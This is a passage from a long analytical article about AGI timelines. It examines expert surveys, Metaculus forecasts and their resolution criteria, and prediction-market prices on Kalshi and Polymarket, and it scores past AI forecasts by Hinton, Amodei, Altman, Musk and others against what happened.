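According to Portfolio, Grace and her co-authors think the December 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the addresses came. This matters if company researchers hold different views, and there is some evidence that they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI research could set off explosive growth. Because the sample was small and chosen for prominence, the interviews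 are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing researchers could change the average. Suppose company researchers give the event a 50% chance by 2029 and everyone else gives it 12%. If company researchers make up 5% of the sample, the average is 14%. Raising their share to 20% lifts the average to about 20%, which is a noticeable increase but still leaves the event unlikely. The average would make the event likely only if nearly everyone in the sample worked for a leading company, and such a sample would resemble Klein's callers. There is no single correct share. Someone who wants the view of people who publish on AI already has a suitable sample, while someone who values early access to unreleased models would want more company staff in it.

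The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. This hardly matters for judging Klein's report, since his callers approached him in the weeks after the survey. The survey is the best available measure of what the wider field thought at that time. The field's date for HLMI was more than a decade later than the callers' date for AGI, though HLMI is harder to achieve.

The survey is out of date as a statement of what researchers think in October 2026. The HLMI date moved five years closer in the 14 months between the last two rounds. At that rate, a survey in September 2026 would have produced a date in the mid-2030s. Two rounds are far too few to establish a rate, and researchers' views may since have shifted more slowly, more quickly or in the other direction. Still, 2042 is probably later than researchers would now estimate, and there is reason to be suspicious of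 any article from the autumn of 2026 that presents it as new.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It chooses its experts from among AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, whereas AI Impacts invites everyone who has published in certain places. The Institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Including economists helps with questions about jobs, because a machine learning researcher may know little about what accountants do. But readers have to rely on the Institute's judgement of who counts as a top expert.

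AI Impacts pays people for replying, whatever they say, while the Institute wants to pay them for accuracy. That is one reason the Institute asks panellists to predict what the panel will later agree on, which gives even a vague question an outcome to score. Paying for accuracy can improve a forecast about next year, but it can't do much for one about 2050.

Surveying the same people repeatedly shows how their forecasts change. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these were the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the increases.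 About three quarters of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The shift was modest for nine eventful months, which suggests that forecasts of this kind don't change sharply with every new model.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, using its demanding definition. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

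Those dates leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To put it back, multiply by 80%:

P(by 2039) ≈ 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

In the panel's forecast, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" isn't quite what the panel reported.

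The multiplication would be exact for one person, but it is only approximate for a group, because the median of a set of products needn't equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes at all, at 10%, 25% and 60% in some order. The medians are 80% and 25%, as in the real panel. If the panellists' 2039 answers are 25%, 10% and 60% respectively, their overall chances are 24%, 8% and 30%, with a median of 24%. If the answers are 10%, 60% and 25% instead, the overall chances are 9.5%, 48% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. We can't tell which case is closer to the real panel without the individual answers, so 20% is only a rough estimate.

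The figure for 2029 must be lower than the 20% for 2039. Spreading that 20% evenly over the years from the survey to the end of 2039 gives about 5% by the end of 2029. This is a third of the 15% that AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI in 2023, although HLMI also includes physical work. Part of the difference must be statistical, because AI Impacts averages probabilities, so a confident minority can raise the result, while the Institute reports medians. The panellists also had to allow for the time their colleagues might take to agree.

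The same experts expected much faster progress in software. They gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. Most of them evidently think it will take many years to get from doing a day's programming to outperforming the best professionals in every office occupation. A reader who expects a shorter gap could accept the panel's software forecasts and still reject 2050 as too late.

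The panellists also disagree widely with each other. In 2025 they estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The panel answers every month, so it is worth checking for a newer wave before quoting its dates.

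### The dispute over the slow scenario

A question in LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Robots also load the dishwasher in some homes. One critic objected that this was already close to AGI and that panellists who expected less progress had no option to choose. The critic later pointed out that Metaculus users, who tend to predict fast progress, didn't expect such robots until mid-2032.

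A LEAP co-author, replying in a personal capacity, said that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so anyone who expected even less progress could pick the slow one. The co-author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and added that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. But the co-author accepted that the Institute should have said "best matching" when it published the results.

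That answers half of the complaint. Someone who expects AI to stall can answer honestly, but gives the same answer as someone who expects a robot in the kitchen. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have nudged undecided panellists towards the faster options. But the critic went too far in treating the scenario as nearly AGI. The AI it describes rarely solves difficult research problems and writes novels that still need heavy rewriting, so it would fall well short of the reference event. The objection also doesn't affect the 2050 date, which comes from a separate question in a later wave.

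### Two surveys that writers mistake for timelines

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. Voss reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and he uses the figure in his article about AGI timelines getting longer. Fortune (2025) used it more carefully, to support LeCun's view that larger language models won't reach human-level AI.

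The respondents were judging whether current approaches will be enough, and a researcher can doubt that they will be and still expect somebody to find better ones soon. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that scaling produces AGI by the end of 2029 and a 40% chance that some new method does. If the two are independent, her overall chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. Hassabis, for example, guessed that AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs but still thought it was five to ten years away.

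The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing in early 2025, when training models by rewarding checkable answers was still new. Respondents who were thinking only of larger models and more text may have answered "unlikely" without having any opinion about the newer method. The survey does weaken forecasts that rest on scaling alone, such as those that simply extend trend lines, but it doesn't provide an alternative date.

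The Cybernews poll of October 2026 contains questions of both kinds. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, and concludes that most respondents don't think current progress will be enough. A reader could easily take this to mean that respondents expect a long wait.

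Their answers about dates contradict that. Of the respondents, 23 said AGI already exists, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it within three to five. People who think AGI exists shouldn't also think it needs a breakthrough, so the 54 who called for one were presumably all among the other 80. Of those 80, 45 expected AGI within five years, so at least 19 (54 + 45 − 80) must have thought both that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and that it will arrive by autumn 2031.

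In the poll, 66% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will within five years, but it would be just as wrong to report that two thirds of AI researchers think so. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed, and Playtech gives the number of answers but not the number of invitations. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be nine percentage points either way. Most of the 23 who say AGI has arrived probably have an easier event in mind than the reference event. Without them, 45 of 80 expect AGI within five years, a period that ends almost two years after the deadline of 31 December 2029.

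## Reading forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Most people who answer a survey about AGI lose nothing if they are wrong. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets score forecasts with points or money, so their users have a reason to be careful and to revise their forecasts when news arrives. That incentive is weaker when the event may be years away and people may disagree about whether it has happened.

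### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the "first weakly general AI system" and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system". Users answer these questions by drawing a curve that shows how likely each date is. Metaculus keeps each user's latest curve and averages them, as AI Impacts does, but gives recent ones more weight. Under its published formula, the nth-oldest forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n.

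This means the crowd's forecast depends mostly on a small share of its members. About 1,900 people have answered the question about the first general AI system, but under this formula the newest 60 forecasts carry half of the weight and the newest 200 carry about 90%. A few dozen newcomers can therefore move the date a long way even if nobody else has changed their mind.

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, someone who believes the chance is p but enters q can expect a score of

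p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. A user who believes 30% can expect −0.61 by entering 30% and −0.79 by entering 60%, so exaggerating costs points on average. But points for an AGI forecast can be a long time coming. The weakly general AI question closes on 1 January 2200, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the other one eight days earlier. Anyone who mainly wants points should spend the evening on questions about next month.

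Metaculus' forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. On another of its questions, the median forecast is 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but a reader who quotes all three numbers can't assume that anyone believes them all.

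### Atari games and model Ferraris

The resolution criteria are a bigger problem than the scoring. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains an early wording of the weakly general AI question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria of the other question. Each question requires a single system to meet all four of its conditions.

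| Question | Condition | Relevance to computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Low: a payroll system needn't pass for a person |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a Winograd test (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Some, but far easier than a job |
| Weakly general | Match the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Some for the mathematics, none for the limit on training |
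| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Almost none |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it | Low |
| First general | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions | None |
| First general | Answer at least 75% of exam questions correctly in every subject of a set test, and 90% on average | Fairly high, but it tests knowledge rather than work |
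| First general | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | High for programmers only |

Some of these conditions could delay a "yes" for years after AI can do office work. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last ran in 2019. Developers now train models on so much of the internet that they would struggle to show that their training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Both questions also require a "unified" system, which can, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question, rather than a set of specialised programs joined together. An employer would accept either if it did the accounts correctly.

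In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the betting site Manifold tied to the Metaculus question, one trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the "unified" condition. That bet is not evidence about whether AI can do a paralegal's job.

The opposite error is just as possible, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that the definition of a general AI system is too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because it omits long projects and new scientific ideas. Neither question therefore sets an upper or lower limit on the date of the reference event.

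The question may also resolve to a later date than it should because nobody ran the test sooner. Suppose a model released in 2026 could finish *Montezuma's Revenge* within the limit, but its developer has no commercial reason to try. If a laboratory first runs the test in 2029, on a newer model, the question will probably resolve to a date in 2029. The rules partly allow for late testing, because the official date is when the developer first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide later. But for the earlier date to apply, someone has to go back and test the older model, and people could dispute whether a description that never mentioned the game is enough.

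Some users seem to expect the question on weakly general AI to resolve to a date that has already passed. On 26 October 2026, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance that the date would be no later than 23 September 2026. These users may think that a qualifying system already exists but the required documentation is missing, or they may not have updated their forecasts.

Both questions can also resolve without a test if developers make a "confident credible statement" that a system meets the criteria. The question about the first general AI system can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he chooses. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what developers will say and, for that question, how those three people would vote.

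### Why the dates moved

The last column of this table gives the estimated chance that the first general AI system will arrive by the end of 2029. The estimate assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between the 25% date and the median, the two nearest points that Metaculus publishes.

| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general | Median, first general | First general by end of 2029 |
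|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | 48% |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 36% |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32% |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 42% |

In October 2026, the combined forecast gave a 75% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 1 November 2029, which implies a chance of just over 75% by the end of that year.

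The median forecast date for the first general AI system moved more than three years later during 2025 and has since moved most of the way back. The forecast probability that such a system arrives by the end of 2029 changed less, falling from about one half to one third and then recovering to two fifths. Working out this probability is a better way to judge a claim about 2029 than relying on the median, which can move by years when forecasters change their minds only about the 2030s.

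Part of the slip in the median date for weakly general AI doesn't require forecasters to have changed their minds. In July 2023, the median was January 2026, two and a half years away (Lifeboat Foundation, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 2023). Three years later, it was August 2028, about two years away. A forecaster who always gives an event a 25% chance of happening in the next year will always have a median 2.4 years ahead, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the event.

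But AI improved enormously over those three years, so it's surprising that the event came only about five months closer. Most likely, the remaining obstacles were the odd conditions, which general progress in AI does little to satisfy.

The two medians also moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and July 2026. The date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the date for the first general AI system, which sounds much harder, moved eight months earlier. News that AI in general was progressing faster or slower should have moved both dates the same way, so at least one of the changes must have come mainly from something else, such as a question's particular conditions or a change in who had forecast recently.

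Real doubt about AI's progress probably explains some of the shift to later dates on Metaculus in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked people who predict when most purely cognitive labour will be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans. That definition is close to the reference event and involves no Atari games, though FutureSearch says it fits some of these forecasters only loosely. It reported that two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

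The median forecast for weakly general AI didn't start moving earlier until after July 2026. By late October it had moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the first general AI system had moved almost two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between those dates, which is a good reason to expect both events sooner. The release may also have attracted excited newcomers, whose forecasts get the most weight in Metaculus' formula. Both 80,000 Hours and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warn that such platforms may attract people with an unusual interest in technology.

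### From a price to a probability

On Kalshi and Polymarket, if one trader offers 44 cents for "Yes" and another offers 56 cents for "No", the exchange matches them, holds the combined dollar and pays it to whoever turns out to be right. Newspapers then report the 44-cent price as a 44% chance of "Yes".

Traders can sell before the outcome is known. Someone who buys "Yes" at 44 cents can sell it for 55 after an exciting product launch, whether or not AGI ever arrives. Traders can therefore also profit by guessing what other traders will think next month.

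Those who do wait have to lock up their money. Suppose that in December 2026 a contract pays a dollar at the end of 2029 if an event has happened, that savings accounts pay 4% a year, and that the exchange pays no interest on stakes. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to receive 30 cents in three years. Today that is worth

0.30 / 1.04³ ≈ 0.27,

or 27 cents, because 27 cents in a savings account would grow to about 30.

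Market prices for distant events can be too high as well as too low, because people who bet on "No" lock up their money too. Multiplying every price by 1.04³, or about 1.12, therefore wouldn't reliably correct it. The same trader thinks "No" has a 70% chance, so a "No" share is worth 62 cents to her today, and she will buy one only if "Yes" costs 38 cents or more. At any price for "Yes" between 27 and 38 cents, she does better to leave her money in the bank. If every informed trader agreed with her, the price could stay anywhere in that range and nobody would correct it.

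The price can be badly wrong for unlikely events. If all well-informed traders put the chance at 5%, "No" is worth 84 cents to them, and they have no reason to buy it until "Yes" costs nearly 16 cents. An enthusiast could keep the price of "Yes" at 15 cents, which implies three times the right probability.

Fees widen the range. With a fee of two cents per contract, the trader who believes the probability is 30% won't trade at prices between 25 and 40 cents. An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done, so readers should check the current rules before correcting a price.

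The quoted price may also come from very little trading. In March 2026, Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, listed the contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 48 cents for "Yes" and 57 cents for "No". It reported an implied probability of 48%, but the "No" price implied 43%. The two prices add up to five cents more than $1. For the equivalent 2027 contract the excess was only one cent, which suggests that fewer people were competing to trade the 2030 contract.

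Even contracts that settle within days can be mispriced when the market is new. Fortune (2026) cited a report by the research firm Allium, which found that prices of Kalshi's contracts on AI computing power typically differed from the final value by around 10% two days before closing. Traders in AGI contracts have to predict an event years away rather than a number due within days, and a few large bets can move prices in a thinly traded market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with a stake in AI companies might place such bets to influence public beliefs about AGI.

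### A bet on what OpenAI will announce

The wording of Kalshi's contract matters even more than these corrections. The contract pays "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on Solflare, a cryptocurrency app that lists it. OpenAI is the only source for the outcome, and the listed rules don't define AGI. In April 2026, the prices were 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for before 2028 and 44 cents for before 2030. In January, TechBullion had reported 40% for an announcement before 2030.

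The contract has the same deadline as the reference event, but its 44% depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI. It would pay nothing if Google built the system first and OpenAI never claimed to have one, and it would pay in full if OpenAI announced AGI based on a model that still couldn't be trusted with a small firm's accounts.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two events could be. Suppose the reference event has a 30% chance. If it happens, OpenAI has an 80% chance of announcing AGI by the deadline, and if it doesn't, OpenAI has a 25% chance of announcing it anyway. The chance that the contract pays is then

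0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 41.5%.

A trader could therefore pay about 40 cents for the contract while thinking the reference event is quite unlikely. If OpenAI were more cautious about using the word, the contract could be worth less than the event's probability would suggest.

Traders could dispute what counts as an announcement by OpenAI. In September 2026, after the April prices, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI was here. A trader holding "Yes" could argue that this counts, and a trader holding "No" could answer that a personal opinion isn't a company statement. TechBullion also mentions a price of 9% on Polymarket for AGI by 2027 but doesn't quote the conditions, so the difference from Kalshi's price could come from the rules as easily as from the traders' opinions.

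OpenAI's employees may know about an announcement before anyone else. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information, and that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Inside information makes a price more accurate shortly before a launch, but it also discourages outsiders, who risk losing to someone who already knows the outcome. It helps little with forecasts about 2029, because insiders don't yet know what will happen then.

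### Samotsvety's forecast is from 2023

A small team can explain the reasoning behind its forecast, which a market price doesn't reveal. The best-known example is Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Eight of its members met on 21 January 2023 to update their AGI forecast, according to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, 2023). TechBullion dates the update to January 2026, and so presents a forecast from before GPT-4 as new.

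On average, the eight Samotsvety forecasters gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and their median years averaged 2041. Samotsvety published every member's numbers, which ranged from 20% to 40% for AGI by 2030 and from 2034 to 2060 for the median year. The team also estimated that AGI by 2030 would be roughly a fifth more likely, or about 37%, if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

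Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts, and told members to follow the spirit of that definition. The definition doesn't require robotics, although 80,000 Hours lists it as the same one Metaculus uses. It still differs from the reference event, because a system could do office work for years while judges in the test could still tell it from a person.

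The team acknowledged that its track record came mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months, and that members who found AI important may have been more likely to take part. Most members had also read the same long report on AI risk and discussed it section by section over several weeks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the eight forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

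The 31% needs adjusting by late 2026. On average, the team's members gave 2026 as the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving. If that year ends without AGI, the chance by 2030 is about 23% on the team's own numbers, because 21 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall between then and 2030. This calculation accounts for the time that has passed but not for new AI capabilities since January 2023, which would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot.

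Other skilled forecasters gave much later dates at about the same time. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters used Metaculus' definition, and their median answer was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. The definition's model car requirement and the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explain some of the gap. Interest in AI probably explains some of it too, since Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on the subject. In spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave a median of 2047, though for a stricter event.

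## Checking forecasters against what happened

Surveyed researchers, superforecasters and company leaders give dates for AGI that differ by a decade or more, and nobody can check those dates yet. But the same groups have forecast smaller things, such as next year's test scores, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Comparisons are fairest when everyone answered the same questions, because someone who forecasts only easy things will have an excellent record.

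### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A survey run by the website AI Digest provides a real example. Around the start of 2025, it asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models during the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the answers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians score

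[(1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²] / 3 ≈ 0.26.

That score is slightly worse than saying 50% every time, although two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone. If OpenAI had not changed the second rating, the score would have been 0.12. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

When forecasting a quantity, people can give a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. For each AI test, between 70% and 87% of respondents' ranges contained the actual score, so people were about as confident as they should have been. For the revenue of AI companies, only 58% of ranges contained the actual figure. This is a rough check, because a single surprising result can fall outside nearly everyone's range.

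### Test scores and revenue

The AI Digest's 421 respondents were mostly enthusiasts who found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check). They were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) and 13 too low for OSWorld (simple computer tasks), but 7 too high for SWE-bench Verified (real software problems).

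The forecasters' median for FrontierMath, 40%, was close to the actual result of 40.7% partly by luck. At the end of 2024, while people were still answering, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the news. Epoch AI found that this group's median was about 30 points too low, while the median of those who answered afterwards was about ten points too high.

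Forecasts for 2026 have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including those he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with what happened. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning they project a recent period's sales over a full year.

| Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome |
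|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public), 6 (Todd) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
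| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecasts are the mildest case. The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting them on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached three hours and six minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast and came within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months to go.

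Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Klein's callers, their two to three years would become two to nine, or March 2027 to March 2034. That range does little to settle the claim about 2029, and a ratio taken from forecasts a few months ahead may not hold for longer ones.

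Todd has a stake in the answer, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also scores his own forecasts. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges and the other two were much too low. He says his revenue forecast for 2026 may turn out too high. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also paid too little attention to improvements in low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but if AI doubles its score at a steady rate, that rise takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

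Todd's most dramatic example shouldn't count yet. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He calls his estimate "woefully off" because OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but he also says that formal validation could take several years. If mathematicians find a gap in the proof that nobody can repair, 7% may look reasonable again.

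Forecasters have also overestimated some things. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. The evidence that people underestimate AI is therefore strongest for benchmark scores and company revenue.

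### Four well-known misses

By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit and four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by its 4 September 2026 edition. The site tracks 11 forecasts in all, drawn from what it calls "the loudest public predictions" about AI. The misses look less alike when you read what each person said.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it is a poor test of his forecast, which was about how well AI would do the work. It is still some evidence against the forecast, because hospitals were short of radiologists and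 would have had a strong reason to use software that did the whole job better.

Dario Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may". A fair judge should score the 90% forecast rather than the hedged 12-month one.

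If Amodei meant all programmers, he was far off. Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that Americans put on the code-sharing site GitHub. If he meant only Anthropic, he was closer but still too early. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that staff added to shared projects. An Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code* reported about 80% for May, so the company had apparently still not reached 90% fourteen months after the forecast.

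Redwood Research interprets Amodei's words as meaning roughly a 65% chance within six months. A single miss at that confidence isn't strong evidence of bad judgement. Redwood Research was more concerned that he hadn't clearly admitted the miss.

At the same event, Amodei predicted with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence that within two to four years AI would do basically any remote work that people do. That forecast is close to the reference event, and the four years end in March 2029. He later told Patel that AI had improved about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size would matter little in a 20-year forecast, but here a delay of even one year would move the end date to March 2030.

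Sam Altman made a softer prediction in January 2025, writing that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents for everyday tasks struggled to find users in 2025, but by September Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year. AI Forecast Ledger's verdict is reasonable if Altman was predicting that agents would be working in ordinary offices by December, but it is harsh given his actual wording, which was so hedged that almost nothing could have proved it false.

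AI Forecast Ledger gives a deadline of the end of 2025 for Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than the smartest human. Musk said "within two years", which also allows for part of 2026. The extra months don't help him much because his standard was so high, but he also said "probably", so he never claimed to be certain of 2025.

### Why the two scorecards disagree

AI Forecast Ledger and Todd both find company leaders' forecasts too early, but they give opposite impressions overall, mainly because they chose different forecasts. Todd relies heavily on panels and surveys, where the typical answer is moderate, while AI Forecast Ledger looks for predictions that attracted attention, which tend to be extreme. Suppose 100 people forecast when AI will pass a certain exam, and their dates are spread evenly around the true one. If newspapers quote only the ten earliest dates, every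 forecast the public hears will be too early, even though the group as a whole was right.

Forecasts of fast progress can also be checked sooner. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can fail in 2025, but AI Forecast Ledger also tracks Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, which can't be confirmed until the decade is nearly over. A new scorecard will therefore show many failed forecasts by optimists and few correct ones by sceptics.

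Sceptics have also made predictions that failed, but these often get less attention. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2023 prediction by Jessica Taylor that AI in 2025 would probably still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy, similar to one she had written. She has since marked the prediction false and said she underestimated the progress of language models.

Yes-or-no verdicts add to the difference. If the forecast was 90% after six months and the result was 80% after 14, AI Forecast Ledger counts a miss, whereas Todd would count a delay. The only hit raises a similar problem. It comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. But people can sensibly bet on events they think unlikely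 if the odds are good enough, so winning the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected the medal.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. Its own publisher, AI Futures Project, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimating how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, about a third of the predicted pace.

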